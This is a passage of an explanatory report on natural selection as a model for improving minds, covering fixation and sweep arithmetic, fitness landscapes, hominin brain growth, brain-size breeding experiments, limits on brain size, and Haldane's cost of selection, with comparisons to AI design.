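# Biological evolution and its limits as a model for improving minds and designing AI

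## How natural selection improves a mind

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when inherited differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed the idea in 1858 to explain why living things fit their surroundings so well, and biologists still regard it as the main source of complex adaptations, including the brain. Before people built computers, it had produced the only general intelligence anyone knew of. Some computer scientists and philosophers use the brain's evolutionary history to estimate how hard intelligence is to make. Others copy the process to design software, or treat its outcome as a warning, since a process that favours offspring produced people who want many other things. Critics of these approaches hold that learning, culture and deliberate explanation can improve thought faster and further than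 selection does.

These arguments depend on what selection actually does, and the simplest way to see that is to follow one gene.

### One variant, from its first copy to its last rival

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how a body grows or works, and a copying error, called a mutation, can turn it into a new variant. In a population of 10,000 early humans who live partly by remembering where food is, one mutation might improve memory a little, so that its carrier learns where fruit trees are sooner than their neighbours do. Selection can then act, because individuals differ (variation), children tend to receive the difference from their parents (inheritance), and the difference affects how many children individuals have.

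In biology, fitness means expected reproductive success. It is an expected value because chance events, such as a lightning strike, also affect how many offspring any one individual leaves. Suppose carrying one copy of the memory variant raises fitness by 1%, so that carriers leave an average of 101 offspring for every 100 left by the same number of non-carriers. Geneticists write this advantage as s = 0.01.

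Natural selection favors a better memory only if it leads to more offspring, which it may not. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares two imaginary species that reach the same adult ability. One has 98% of that ability at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month of learning. The first wins because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage where surroundings change too quickly for genes to track, and a better memory needs such surroundings to spread. Zador's example is an animal that can inherit a tendency to look for trees but must learn where the fruit is.

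At first, the main threat to a new variant is chance, because it exists in a single copy and family sizes vary at random. Even a beneficial variant has about a 37% chance of disappearing in its first generation, according to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, and the danger continues for many generations. R. A. Fisher developed a method for analyzing this problem in 1922. J. B. S. Haldane then extended it and found that a variant's chance of ultimate survival is about 2s, where s is its fitness advantage, as Charlesworth (2022) recounts in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*. For the memory variant that is 2%, so 98 in 100 such improvements vanish. A variant with a 10% advantage still fails about 80% of the time. The rule is an approximation for small s, and within that range it is supported by the simulations in *Establishment and equilibrium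 levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, which used 200,000 runs for each value of s.

Mutation would have to produce the same improvement about 50 times, on average, before one copy became established. Charlesworth concludes that two populations under the same selection pressure may adapt through different genes, because chance determines which useful variant spreads. Human resistance to malaria, for example, arose in several separate ways.

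Once the variant is common enough to be safe from accidents, its growth is close to compound interest. Each person carries two copies of the gene, so a population of N people holds 2N copies, here 20,000. The ratio of new copies to old ones starts near 1 to 20,000, grows by about 1% per generation, and has to end near 20,000 to 1. That is growth by a factor of (2N)², which takes

(2/s) ln(2N) generations,

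where ln is the natural logarithm. With these numbers the answer is about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years at 25 years each. Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, has the same formula for 20,000 gene copies and a 10% advantage, and gets 198 generations. The size of the advantage matters far more than the size of the population, a point that Roberts and Josephs (2026) make in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*. Ten times the advantage cuts the time to a tenth, whereas ten times the population lengthens it by less than a quarter.

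The variant's share of all copies follows an S-shaped curve. According to the formula, the variant takes about 530 generations to reach 1%, another 920 to go from 1% to 99%, and 530 more to replace the remaining copies of other variants. Biologists call the completed replacement a substitution.

The figure of 50,000 years is rough and probably too long. *Sweeps in time* uses a different approximation, 2 ln(2Ns)/s, which here gives about 1,060 generations, or some 26,500 years. The estimates differ mainly because variants that survive their early generations mostly had a lucky start. In Fisher's calculation for variants with no advantage, only 2% survive 100 generations, but those that do average about 50 copies each by then. Both estimates also depend on the advantage and the population staying constant for tens of thousands of years, and neither includes the wait for a mutation that succeeds.

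Geneticists use the same arithmetic in reverse to estimate the strength of selection in real populations. *Prioritizing natural-selection signals from the deep-sequencing genomic data suggests multi-variant adaptation* compares how common certain variants are in Tibetans and Han Chinese, assumes the two groups separated 360 to 600 generations ago, and solves for the selection coefficient, s.

Many variants can spread at once, so selection is not limited to one substitution every 50,000 years. The dispute over how many can do so goes back to a calculation Haldane published in 1957.

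### Fitness landscapes and local peaks

Evolving a mind takes a long series of such substitutions, which biologists picture as a walk across a fitness landscape. The landscape maps every possible genotype (the full set of gene variants an individual carries) to its fitness, with similar genotypes placed next to each other. Height represents fitness, a mutation is usually a short step, and selection moves the population uphill.

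Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection describes how quickly average fitness rises. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a form of the theorem in which the average fitness of a population without mutation rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. Selection therefore requires differences in fitness, and it eventually removes them. The gain is tiny while the memory variant is rare, greatest when the two variants are about equally common, and zero once everyone has the memory variant. Further improvement then requires new mutations.

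Natural selection can leave a population stuck at a local peak, a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, even if fitter genotypes exist further away. Suppose that a much better memory would require both a larger brain and a longer childhood, and that either change alone would reduce the number of offspring. Selection would remove each mutation that arose on its own, and the population would not evolve the better memory, however good the combination would have been.

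A population may even fail to settle on the highest fitness peak available. When mutations are frequent, most offspring of parents on a tall, narrow peak are much less fit than their parents, while most offspring of parents on a lower, broader peak are nearly as fit as theirs. Harris shows mathematically that organisms on the broader peak can outcompete those on the taller one, and notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this "survival of the flattest".

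### Genes, brains and what passes between them

Behaviour can improve through learning and culture as well as selection. In the example, selection changes the genomes of a population over hundreds of generations, while each forager learns where fruit is ripe this month. Biologists and psychologists define learning as a lasting change in an individual's behaviour that results from experience. It alters one brain over minutes or years and ends when that brain dies. If the forager shows its children the trees, or teaches them to crack a hard nut, the knowledge survives in them, though they neither inherited it genetically nor discovered it themselves. This is culture, which changes what passes between brains. A good technique can spread through a whole population within a lifetime without any genetic change.

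Selection and learning both shape any real animal, but experimenters can sometimes separate their effects. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity. Zador reports that when foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups grow up to dig like their biological parents, so the difference is inherited genetically, not learned from the mother. He describes selection and learning as nested loops. The outer loop, selection, runs over generations and shapes the brain an animal is born with, while the inner loop, learning, runs within the animal's lifetime.

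A comparison of sizes shows how much the outer loop has to leave to other processes. The unit is the bit, the information gained by ruling out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases. There are four kinds of base, so identifying one takes two halvings, or two bits. *The complete sequence of a human genome* reports 3.055 billion bases without the Y chromosome, and adding the Y chromosome brings the total to about 3.1 billion. At two bits each, that is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, roughly what fits on a compact disc.

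The human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to one another. Storing just one bit for each would take the capacity of 16,000 genomes. A wiring diagram needs far more, because it has to identify the cell at the far end of each connection. Zador estimates that this takes 37 bits per synapse, enough to pick one cell out of 100 billion. That comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits for the whole brain, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. He calls the gap at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than his figures support. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, consider only the cortex and put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude. The inputs are also uncertain, though no plausible correction would close the gap. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues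 that the number of nerve cells could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that its genome could hold a complete table of their connections many times over. The human genome is too small to hold such a table for the human brain, so it has to encode rules for growing one, such as which types of cell connect to which. These rules do not settle every detail. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) stresses that the environment and random events during development also influence the wiring. Genes specify a brain that can learn, and experience then fills in what no genome could list, such as the words of a language or the way home.

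Zador's main point, though, is that the learner is far from blank. Spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours. Short rules can evidently build a good deal of ready-made skill, and Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much with artificial neural networks, programs made of simple linked units. They trained a small network of about 2,000 adjustable numbers to act as a genome and generate the 600,000 connection strengths of a larger one. Before any training, the larger network recognised 94% of handwritten digits, against 10% for a random network and 98% for a fully trained one. The same "genome" didn't help when the task changed to pictures of clothing, and on colour photographs the compressed networks started ahead but learned no faster. Some of the rules extracted from the photographs did help a network that had to read house numbers. The experiment is good evidence that compact rules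 can encode skill, but much weaker evidence that they can encode a talent for learning, which is what the memory variant supplies.

This report uses "knowledge" in a wide sense, to mean information adapted to a purpose, whether it is in genes, brains, texts or programs. A forager's memory of where fruit trees grow is knowledge, and so is a gene variant that helps the forager remember it. Such knowledge can exist without anyone understanding it or holding it as a belief, and the physicist David Deutsch builds a theory on this point.

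A genome holds less knowledge, in this sense, than it can store. In *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (2025), Peck and Waxman start from the estimate that selection preserves at least 7% of the human sequence against change, which comes to about 49 megabytes, or the text of some 80 books. They then argue against relying on this way of counting, because when genes interact strongly, a population can sit on a local fitness peak where any single change is harmful, even though selection has never altered most of the sequence.

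### Selection and learning in computers

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that varies candidates, scores them and builds on the best. To make a robot walk, for example, a programmer might write 100 control programs that differ at random, run each one and measure how far the robot gets. The computer keeps the ten best, copies them with small random changes to make 100 new programs, and repeats. The distance walked serves as fitness, though unlike fitness in nature, it was chosen by the programmer. The method works without a theory of walking or an explanation of why a candidate failed, but it needs a great many trials because each one returns only a score, which doesn't show what change to try next.

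Gradient descent extracts more information from each trial than natural selection does. Training a neural network starts by measuring the error of its output on some examples. The computer then uses calculus to find, for all the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters) at once, which way to change each one to reduce the error and how much the error would respond. It moves all the parameters a small step in those directions and measures the error again. This works only where the error changes smoothly as the parameters change, which a count of offspring, for example, does not. Where it works, gradient descent is much more efficient, which is why Shuvaev and colleagues used it for both the "evolution" and the "learning" in their model. Nearly all large AI systems of the 2020s were trained mostly by gradient descent.

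### How fast and how far

The arguments over natural selection and the mind depend on how fast and how much selection can improve cognition. Writers on both sides sometimes treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the other.

A model of fitness landscapes that Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s shows that how far selection can improve a genome depends on how much its parts interact. Peck and Waxman apply the model to a genome of 5 million bases that starts out random. If no base affects the value of any other, selection always reaches the highest peak, after changing about three quarters of the bases, or 3.75 million. If every base affects all the others, the population stops on a local peak after about 17 substitutions, with only one base in 300,000 changed. If substitutions came one after another and each took 2,000 generations, a figure chosen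 only for illustration, the first population would take 7.5 billion generations to reach the best possible genotype, while the second would stop after 34,000, close to where it began. Real genomes lie between these extremes, since interactions between genes are common but not every gene affects all the others.

If selection worked ten times faster, both populations would reach their final peaks sooner, but neither peak would be higher. Slow selection likewise does not limit what a population can reach in unlimited time. Speed limits the result only when time is limited. The human brain had a few million years to diverge from that of its nearest living relatives, so any limit on the speed of selection also limited how far it could diverge in that period.

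## Wallace's doubt, and what selection on brains has gained and cost

Wallace came to think that natural selection, the theory he shared with Darwin, could not have produced the human brain no matter how much time it had. He raised the doubt in a few sentences at the end of an 1869 article and gave the full argument a year later.

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, Wallace started from a rule that Darwin also accepted, that selection improves an organ only while the improvement is useful to its owner. Selection makes a creature just enough better than its competitors to survive, and never improves it for future needs. Wallace then put a gorilla's brain at about 30 cubic inches (490 ml) and the averages for human groups at 77 to 94 cubic inches (1,260 to 1,540 ml). The few prehistoric skulls then known were not much smaller than those of living people.

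Wallace took brain size to be perhaps the most important measure of intellect. He thought hunter-gatherers, whom he called "savages", needed hardly more intellect than the animals around them. He claimed that they hunted no more cleverly than jaguars or wolves, and that some of them counted only to three or five. He concluded that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them, and that the one they had was "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor". He saw a similar surplus in the human hand, the singing voice and the capacity for geometry. He inferred that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders shape wheat and dray-horses for their own purposes. He allowed that this explanation might be wrong, but thought the surplus would still need explaining.

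Darwin worried about the article before he read it. In *To A. R. Wallace 27 March 1869*, he hoped that Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own & my child". After reading it, he praised everything but its treatment of humans in *To A. R. Wallace 14 April 1869*. He wrote that he differed "grievously" from Wallace on that subject and saw no need for an additional cause.

Darwin explained why he disagreed with Wallace in *The Descent of Man* (1871). People with the simplest technology, he wrote, had spread more widely than any other highly organised animal by using language, weapons, traps, rafts and fire. He held that these inventions came directly from observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, so he could not understand how Wallace could think such powers useless to the people who had them. Similarly, he argued that chipping a flint or throwing a stone accurately already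 demands a very good hand.

### Is ability beyond present need a puzzle?

Wallace's weakest premise is his low estimate of the intellect a forager's life requires. Huxley, in *Mr. Darwin's Critics* (1871), argued that a good hunter does more intellectual work than an ordinary Englishman. The American philosopher Chauncey Wright, in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870), pointed to language, which every human group has. He suggested that even slight skill in language might take more brain power than great skill in anything else. If so, the ability that takes the most brain power in a philosopher is one that foragers also use every day.

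Brain size was also a doubtful measure. SciPer's *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection*, an index entry for a review of Wallace's book, records the objection that elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

Even if foragers had led undemanding lives, Wallace's conclusion would not follow from his rule. Selection lifts a creature just above its competitors, but a forager's main competitors include other foragers. Once a better memory has spread through a population, as in the example of the fruit trees, the next improvement has to beat it, so nothing makes the process stop slightly above the level of an ape.

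A useful ability can also serve purposes that had no part in its evolution. A hand that can shape flint can also play a piano, and selection needed no foresight to produce it. Wallace's own evidence supports this reading, since he thought a forager's brain could do far more advanced work if "cultivated and developed". That implies that much of the gap between a forager and a mathematician comes from training, so the amount of geometry a people does is a poor guide to how hard their brains are working.

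Wallace was right that selection cannot enlarge a brain for the sake of later uses. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so each increase had to benefit the people who first had it, or at least do them no net harm. Fossils can show whether brains grew in small enough steps for that, and breeding experiments can show the drawbacks of such steps.

### Seven million years of brain growth

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the brains of the earliest hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, at around 350 ml. The average for *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age and has since fallen. The rise to that peak was a fourfold increase over some seven million years, or about 280,000 generations of 25 years, an average of only 0.0005% per generation.

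Most of the growth came in the second half of that period. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a brain volume of 450 ml for *Australopithecus* about three million years ago and 1,350 to 1,500 ml for modern humans and Neanderthals. Some later species still had small brains. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 ml but made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 ml.

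Researchers disagree about when human brains grew. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies and found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Each followed a long period with little change. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a gradual trend with large steps at about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago. The earlier step, an 80% expansion, coincided with the greatest spread of short-lived lakes in the East African Rift.

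The timing of the growth matters to Wallace's argument because it bears on how brains grew. They might have grown gradually within each species, as ordinary selection on individuals would predict, or they might have stayed much the same throughout each species' existence and grown in jumps when new species formed.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tried to separate these possibilities. They collected 285 measurements of skull capacity and matched each with an age, a species and a body mass. Many of those values are uncertain, so they ran their analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with different plausible values and a different plausible family tree. They accepted an effect only if it was statistically significant in 95% of the runs.

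Within species, later individuals had larger brains for their body size than earlier ones. Between species, date had no significant effect once the analysis allowed for body mass, and the number of times a lineage had split did not predict brain size either. New species seem to have started from the relative brain size their ancestors had reached. Relative brain size also grew faster in more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

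A weakness of this result is that 184 of the 285 skulls had no matching estimate of body mass, so the team used values drawn from the range known for the species. The main result held when they repeated the analysis under many other assumptions, including a different way of filling in the missing values. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* nonetheless interprets the record the opposite way, and finds too many long periods of stasis for social competition or any other process within species to have driven the trend. The two interpretations may conflict less than they seem to, because Püschel and colleagues fit a single trend to each species, and a species whose brain size stayed the same for half a million years and then increased quickly would still show an upward trend.

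If the 2024 analysis is right, changes within populations, the level at which selection works, were enough to produce the growth of the brain. The skulls cannot show what the extra tissue was for. Püschel and colleagues note that acceleration fits a feedback loop in which larger brains made culture, technology or language more complex, and this complexity made a larger brain more valuable. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also finds acceleration, in a comparison across species. Its best model combines acceleration with a steady trend toward larger brains, but fits only slightly better than a model with acceleration alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has used the hominin record to argue about the returns on better cognition in machines.

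Brain size could change faster than its slow average rate. Gingerich estimates the typical change from one generation to the next at 0.15 standard deviations, almost exactly what biologists measure in living populations of other species. Ten such steps in the same direction would have moved average brain size by 1.5 standard deviations. Since it changed so slowly over hundreds of thousands of generations, most of the steps must have cancelled out.

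### Guppies and flies bred for better minds

Experimenters can make all the steps go in one direction. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies for larger and smaller brains. A brain can be weighed only after death, so they let 75 pairs in each of three populations breed first, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They scored each pair by how much larger or smaller the parents' brains were than expected for their body size. Offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded the large-brained lines, and offspring of the bottom quarter founded the small-brained ones.

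*Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that after two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were 9.0% larger than in the small-brained lines for females and 7.7% larger for males. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more nerve cells. These figures compare lines bred in opposite directions, so the gain over the original fish was smaller. If both kinds of line changed by the same amount, each changed by about 2% per generation at the start, roughly 4,000 times the hominin average.

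The breeders could work so fast partly because they did not have to wait for new mutations. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* takes the quick, similar response in all three populations as a sign that the necessary gene variants were already present. The breeders also chose parents for one trait, and fed and protected the fish regardless of any disadvantages that trait brought.

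Larger brains helped the fish with some kinds of learning. Large-brained females did better in a test that required them to tell quantities apart to get food. In Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), *A larger brain confers a benefit*, large-brained males were quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female. The psychologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the quantity test showed better learning, and the experimenters defended that conclusion in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. A later result supports some caution. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, 96 females from the seventh generation took a test in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and brain size did not predict how they went about learning it.

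Bushwick reports in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost* that the large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring. The females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, and their smaller guts did not digest food any more efficiently. This is what the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts, since it holds that an animal can support a larger brain only by saving energy elsewhere, for instance on its gut. However, *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found that large-brained males also had more of the traits that attract females.

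Other animals may make different trade-offs for larger brains. Wilcox, in *Expensive Organs*, notes that comparisons among primates do not support a trade-off between gut and brain. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped propose the hypothesis, is wary of extending the guppy result and asks for similar experiments in mammals in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*.

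Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies directly for their ability to learn. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both flavours without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore left more descendants, and the lines became better learners.

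*A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reports that when food was short, larvae from lines selected for better learning competed less well than larvae from unselected lines. Crossing the selected populations with one another did not remove the handicap, which rules out inbreeding as the cause. The larvae had this handicap whether or not they used their learning ability, so a fly population that lived where learning rarely mattered would probably lose some of that ability.

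### Proposed ceilings

Drawbacks like these might explain why brains have not kept growing. Some of the proposed limits come from animal biology, while others would apply in some form to any physical mind.

The most familiar drawback of a large brain is the energy it needs. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* describes the brain as tissue that grows slowly and uses a lot of energy. An adult human's brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its resting energy, or about 20 watts. In a five-year-old, the brain uses more than half of the body's resting energy. A forager has to find enough food every day to supply that energy for a child who cannot yet contribute much.

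Any physical mind needs power and has to get rid of heat, but the brain operates far from the limit set by physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If each of its 100 trillion synapses passed on ten signals a second, and each signal counted as one bit, the total would be 10¹⁵ bits per second, millions of times lower. The 20-watt limit comes from the food supply and doesn't apply to a computer, which can draw on a power station.

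A mother's pelvis limits how large her baby's head can be at birth. Some biologists think pregnancy ends before the pelvis becomes an obstacle, because the mother can't supply enough energy to continue it. Neither limit determines the size of the adult brain, because a newborn's brain is less than a third of its final volume. Growing the brain after birth avoids the problem but requires a long, helpless infancy. These limits don't apply to an AI, which isn't born.

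Signals take time to cross a brain. The thinnest nerve fibres carry them at about one metre per second, so a signal would need 150 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. The fastest fibres, at about 100 metres per second, would need only 1.5 milliseconds, but they are thick and push the cells further apart. Doubling the number of cells would also roughly quadruple the connections needed to link every cell to every other, so each cell in a larger brain has to connect directly to a smaller share of the others.

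Both problems apply to any physical mind, though at a very different scale. Light crosses 15 centimetres in half a nanosecond, three million times faster than a signal in the fastest nerve. A machine could use that speed to think faster or to spread out, but there is a limit to how far it could do both. Light would take about 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, so delays between parts of a planet-sized mind would be about as long as those between parts of a brain.

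Harmful mutations may also limit how far selection can improve brains. Each child is born with roughly 60 or 70 new mutations, and a large share of human genes are active in the brain, so many of the harmful ones probably impair it slightly. Selection removes slightly harmful variants slowly, while new ones keep arriving. If a brain depended on more genes, more mutations could harm it. This limit arises because genes are inherited with copying errors. A program can be copied exactly and checked against the original, although its designers can still introduce faults.

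The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), propose that mental traits limit one another, so increasing one ability does not necessarily improve the mind as a whole. Stimulants can improve concentration in people who have trouble concentrating and impair performance in people who already concentrate well, which suggests that there is a best level and that performance falls on either side of it. Some people with extraordinary recall find that intrusive details interfere with abstract thought.

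The response to a stimulant depends on brain chemistry, and a few striking cases of memory do not establish a general law. But the underlying conflict is broader, because any system with finite resources has to divide them between looking closely at one thing and watching for others, or between storing details and finding patterns. A designer can't avoid this conflict but, unlike an animal with only one brain, can build several systems that divide their resources differently, or one that changes its settings to suit the task.

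### Why evolution has not done it already

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford, used such costs as the basis of a test for proposed human enhancements. Wallace had asked why people's brains were better than they needed. Bostrom and Sandberg ask why people have not already evolved to have the proposed enhancement. If a simple change in brain chemistry would improve memory, for example, natural selection has had a long time to find it. The lack of a good answer suggests that the change has a hidden cost. They describe three kinds of answer that would remove this suspicion.

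Trade-offs may have changed since humans evolved. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but the extra energy matters little to someone with plenty of food. Surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. Modern life also rewards skills that did not help foragers, such as the ability to read for hours.

What people value may differ from what selection favours. Selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and the large-brained guppies had fewer. A person might gladly accept fewer children in exchange for a larger brain. On this answer, evolution has selected against the improvement rather than missed it, but people need not judge the improvement by its effect on the number of offspring.

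Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. It may lack the materials, as it does for nerves that would carry signals at the speed of light. The population may be stuck on a local peak, where any small change reduces fitness. Or too few generations may have passed since the change became useful for evolution to complete it.

The test is most useful for small changes to an existing brain, since selection has probably tried many of them. It is much less useful for designing a machine built from different materials, because all three answers can apply at once. Even for human brains, the test is not conclusive. Someone who wants to believe in an enhancement can usually think of a changed trade-off, so that answer needs its own evidence, such as a measurement of the change's drawbacks under modern conditions.

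### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA can show whether selection on the human mind has continued. In the 2024 preprint *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation*, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the DNA of 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with that of 6,510 living people. They looked for gene variants that had steadily become more or less common, beyond what migration and chance would explain, and found 347 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%.

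They then examined polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of many variants, each estimated from its statistical association with a trait in people alive today. Selection had favoured combinations of variants that are now associated with higher intelligence-test scores, higher household income and more years of schooling. It had also favoured combinations now associated with less body fat and a lower risk of schizophrenia.

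This does not establish that people became more intelligent. Nobody in the Neolithic spent years at school or had a household income in the modern sense, and Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits were advantageous in the past. A variant that affects schooling today might have spread because it improved resistance to disease or changed how people stored fat. Parents who carry some of the variants associated with schooling also provide a different home environment, so a score built from such variants partly measures upbringing.

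Differences in ancestry can also mislead. If two groups within a modern sample differ in both their genes and their schooling, variants that are merely more common in one group can appear to affect education. Studies of height had a similar problem. Earlier work had found strong signs of selection for height in Europe, but in 2019 two teams, led by Jeremy Berg and Mashaal Sohail, found much weaker signs when they used association data less affected by ancestry. Akbari and colleagues correct for migration among ancient people, but that correction does not by itself remove bias from the modern data.

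The direction of selection can also reverse. Augustine Kong and colleagues, in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), found that Icelanders with higher polygenic scores for education had fewer children, and that the average score fell slightly between people born in 1910 and those born in 1990. The time Icelanders spent in education rose over the same period.

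## How fast selection can work: the calculations from Haldane to the present

The Icelandic and ancient-DNA studies measured selection in particular populations. Since the 1950s, geneticists have also tried to calculate how fast it can work. Their estimates of the limit for sexually reproducing animals range from about a third of a bit of new genetic information per generation to hundreds or thousands of bits. Most of the disagreement is over the assumption that each genetic improvement requires a separate set of deaths, and some comes from different definitions of "information".

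### Haldane's cost of a substitution

Haldane began *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957) with a problem from cattle breeding. Only one cow in a hundred may combine all the qualities a breeder wants, but cattle reproduce so slowly that the breeder cannot cull even half the cows. Haldane thought wild populations were similarly constrained, because they can lose only so many individuals in each generation and every substitution requires some of those losses.

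He counted selective deaths, meaning deaths, or failures to breed, that happen because an individual lacks the favoured variant. The simplest case is a species in which each individual carries one copy of the gene. Let p be the share of the population with the favoured variant, q the share without it, and s the disadvantage of lacking it. In each generation selection removes a fraction sq of the population, and p rises by about spq. For each unit of the rise, the cost is

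sq / spq = 1/p.

The strength of selection, s, cancels out, because weak selection removes fewer individuals per generation but takes proportionally more generations. Adding up 1/p from the starting share, p₀, to 1 gives the total cost of the substitution:

D = ln(1/p₀).

For a variant that starts as one copy in 20,000, D is 9.9, so the selective deaths add up to about ten times the number of individuals alive at any one time. People carry two copies of each gene, which doubles the total if each copy has the same effect. The forager's memory variant would therefore require selective deaths equal to about 20 times the population, or an average of 1% of the population in each of its 2,000 generations.

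Haldane assumed that most favoured variants had been harmful until the environment changed, so they started out very rare. He also allowed for variants that have little effect unless an individual carries two copies, which take more selective deaths to establish. He settled on 30 as a typical value of D. If selection for all improvements together can remove about 10% of the population per generation, then one substitution takes 30/0.1 = 300 generations. He thought this agreed with how slowly species change in the fossil record.

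At that rate, the human lineage could have completed only about 930 substitutions in the 280,000 generations since its split from chimpanzees, but the two genomes differ at tens of millions of places. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura used Haldane's limit to argue that most such differences are neutral, meaning they spread by chance, without selective deaths. Other geneticists questioned the limit itself.

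One objection is that many of the deaths would have happened anyway. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* makes this point by distinguishing hard from soft selection. Under hard selection, a genotype has a fixed chance of surviving, whatever its neighbours are like, while under soft selection individuals compete for a limited number of places. If a forest can feed 10,000 foragers and 20,000 children are born, half of them will die young whether or not a memory variant exists. The variant affects only which children die, so it can spread without causing any extra deaths.

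Soft selection still cannot use more deaths than occur, so the limit depends on what share of all deaths can contribute to adaptation. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, separate this question from the other arguments named after Haldane, which they think earlier writers confused. They model this share for species with any kind of life cycle and conclude that it can be high, which would make Haldane's 10% too cautious.

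Other critics corrected the calculation without rejecting the idea of a cost. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, report the mathematician William Feller's point that Haldane ignored changes in population size as the better variant spreads, and that the true cost may be much lower. Nunney tested Haldane's results with simulations in 2003 and concluded that small populations that could not adapt in isolation could do so when linked into a large one. Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and agreed that Haldane had overestimated the cost. He still thought it high enough to leave most species only a little better than their competitors, a view close to Wallace's.

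The most important reply is that selection can act on many genes at once. One individual can lack several favoured variants, and its death then contributes to the spread of all of them. Suppose that 100 favoured variants are each present in half of a population, that the young outnumber the adults two to one, and that selection removes the half of the young with the fewest favoured variants. The average individual has 50 of the variants, with a standard deviation of 5, and the survivors average 54, so each variant has risen from 50% to 54%. By Haldane's formula, 100 separate rises of that size would require eight times as many deaths as there are adults, but here the number of deaths only equals the number of adults. With 10,000 variants, selecting on all of them together would reduce the deaths required by a factor of 80. Real selection ranks individuals much less accurately, so the real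 reduction is smaller.

### From deaths to bits

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted Haldane's cost into information. He measured the information in an outcome by how unlikely it was to happen by chance. A variant carried by a share p₀ of the population has a probability p₀ of taking over by chance alone. When selection makes it take over, the gain is log₂(1/p₀) bits, or about 14 bits for a variant that starts as one copy in 20,000.

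This is Haldane's ln(1/p₀) in different units, with each unit of cost corresponding to 1/ln 2, or 1.44, bits. Kimura put a species' typical cost at 0.199 per generation, about twice Haldane's 10%, which gives 0.29 bits per generation, or one bit every three or four generations. He estimated that animals had accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. This total equals 12.5 megabytes, less than 2% of what the human genome can store. Kimura took the total as a measure of how much better organised the higher animals are than their Cambrian ancestors.

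Kimura derived the figure of 0.199 from a theoretical principle rather than from measurements. The principle is that a species' mutation rate settles where the total burden of selection is smallest. His conversion also counts the burden of each substitution separately, so the argument about selection on many genes at once applies to it too.

### Worden, MacKay and the effect of sex

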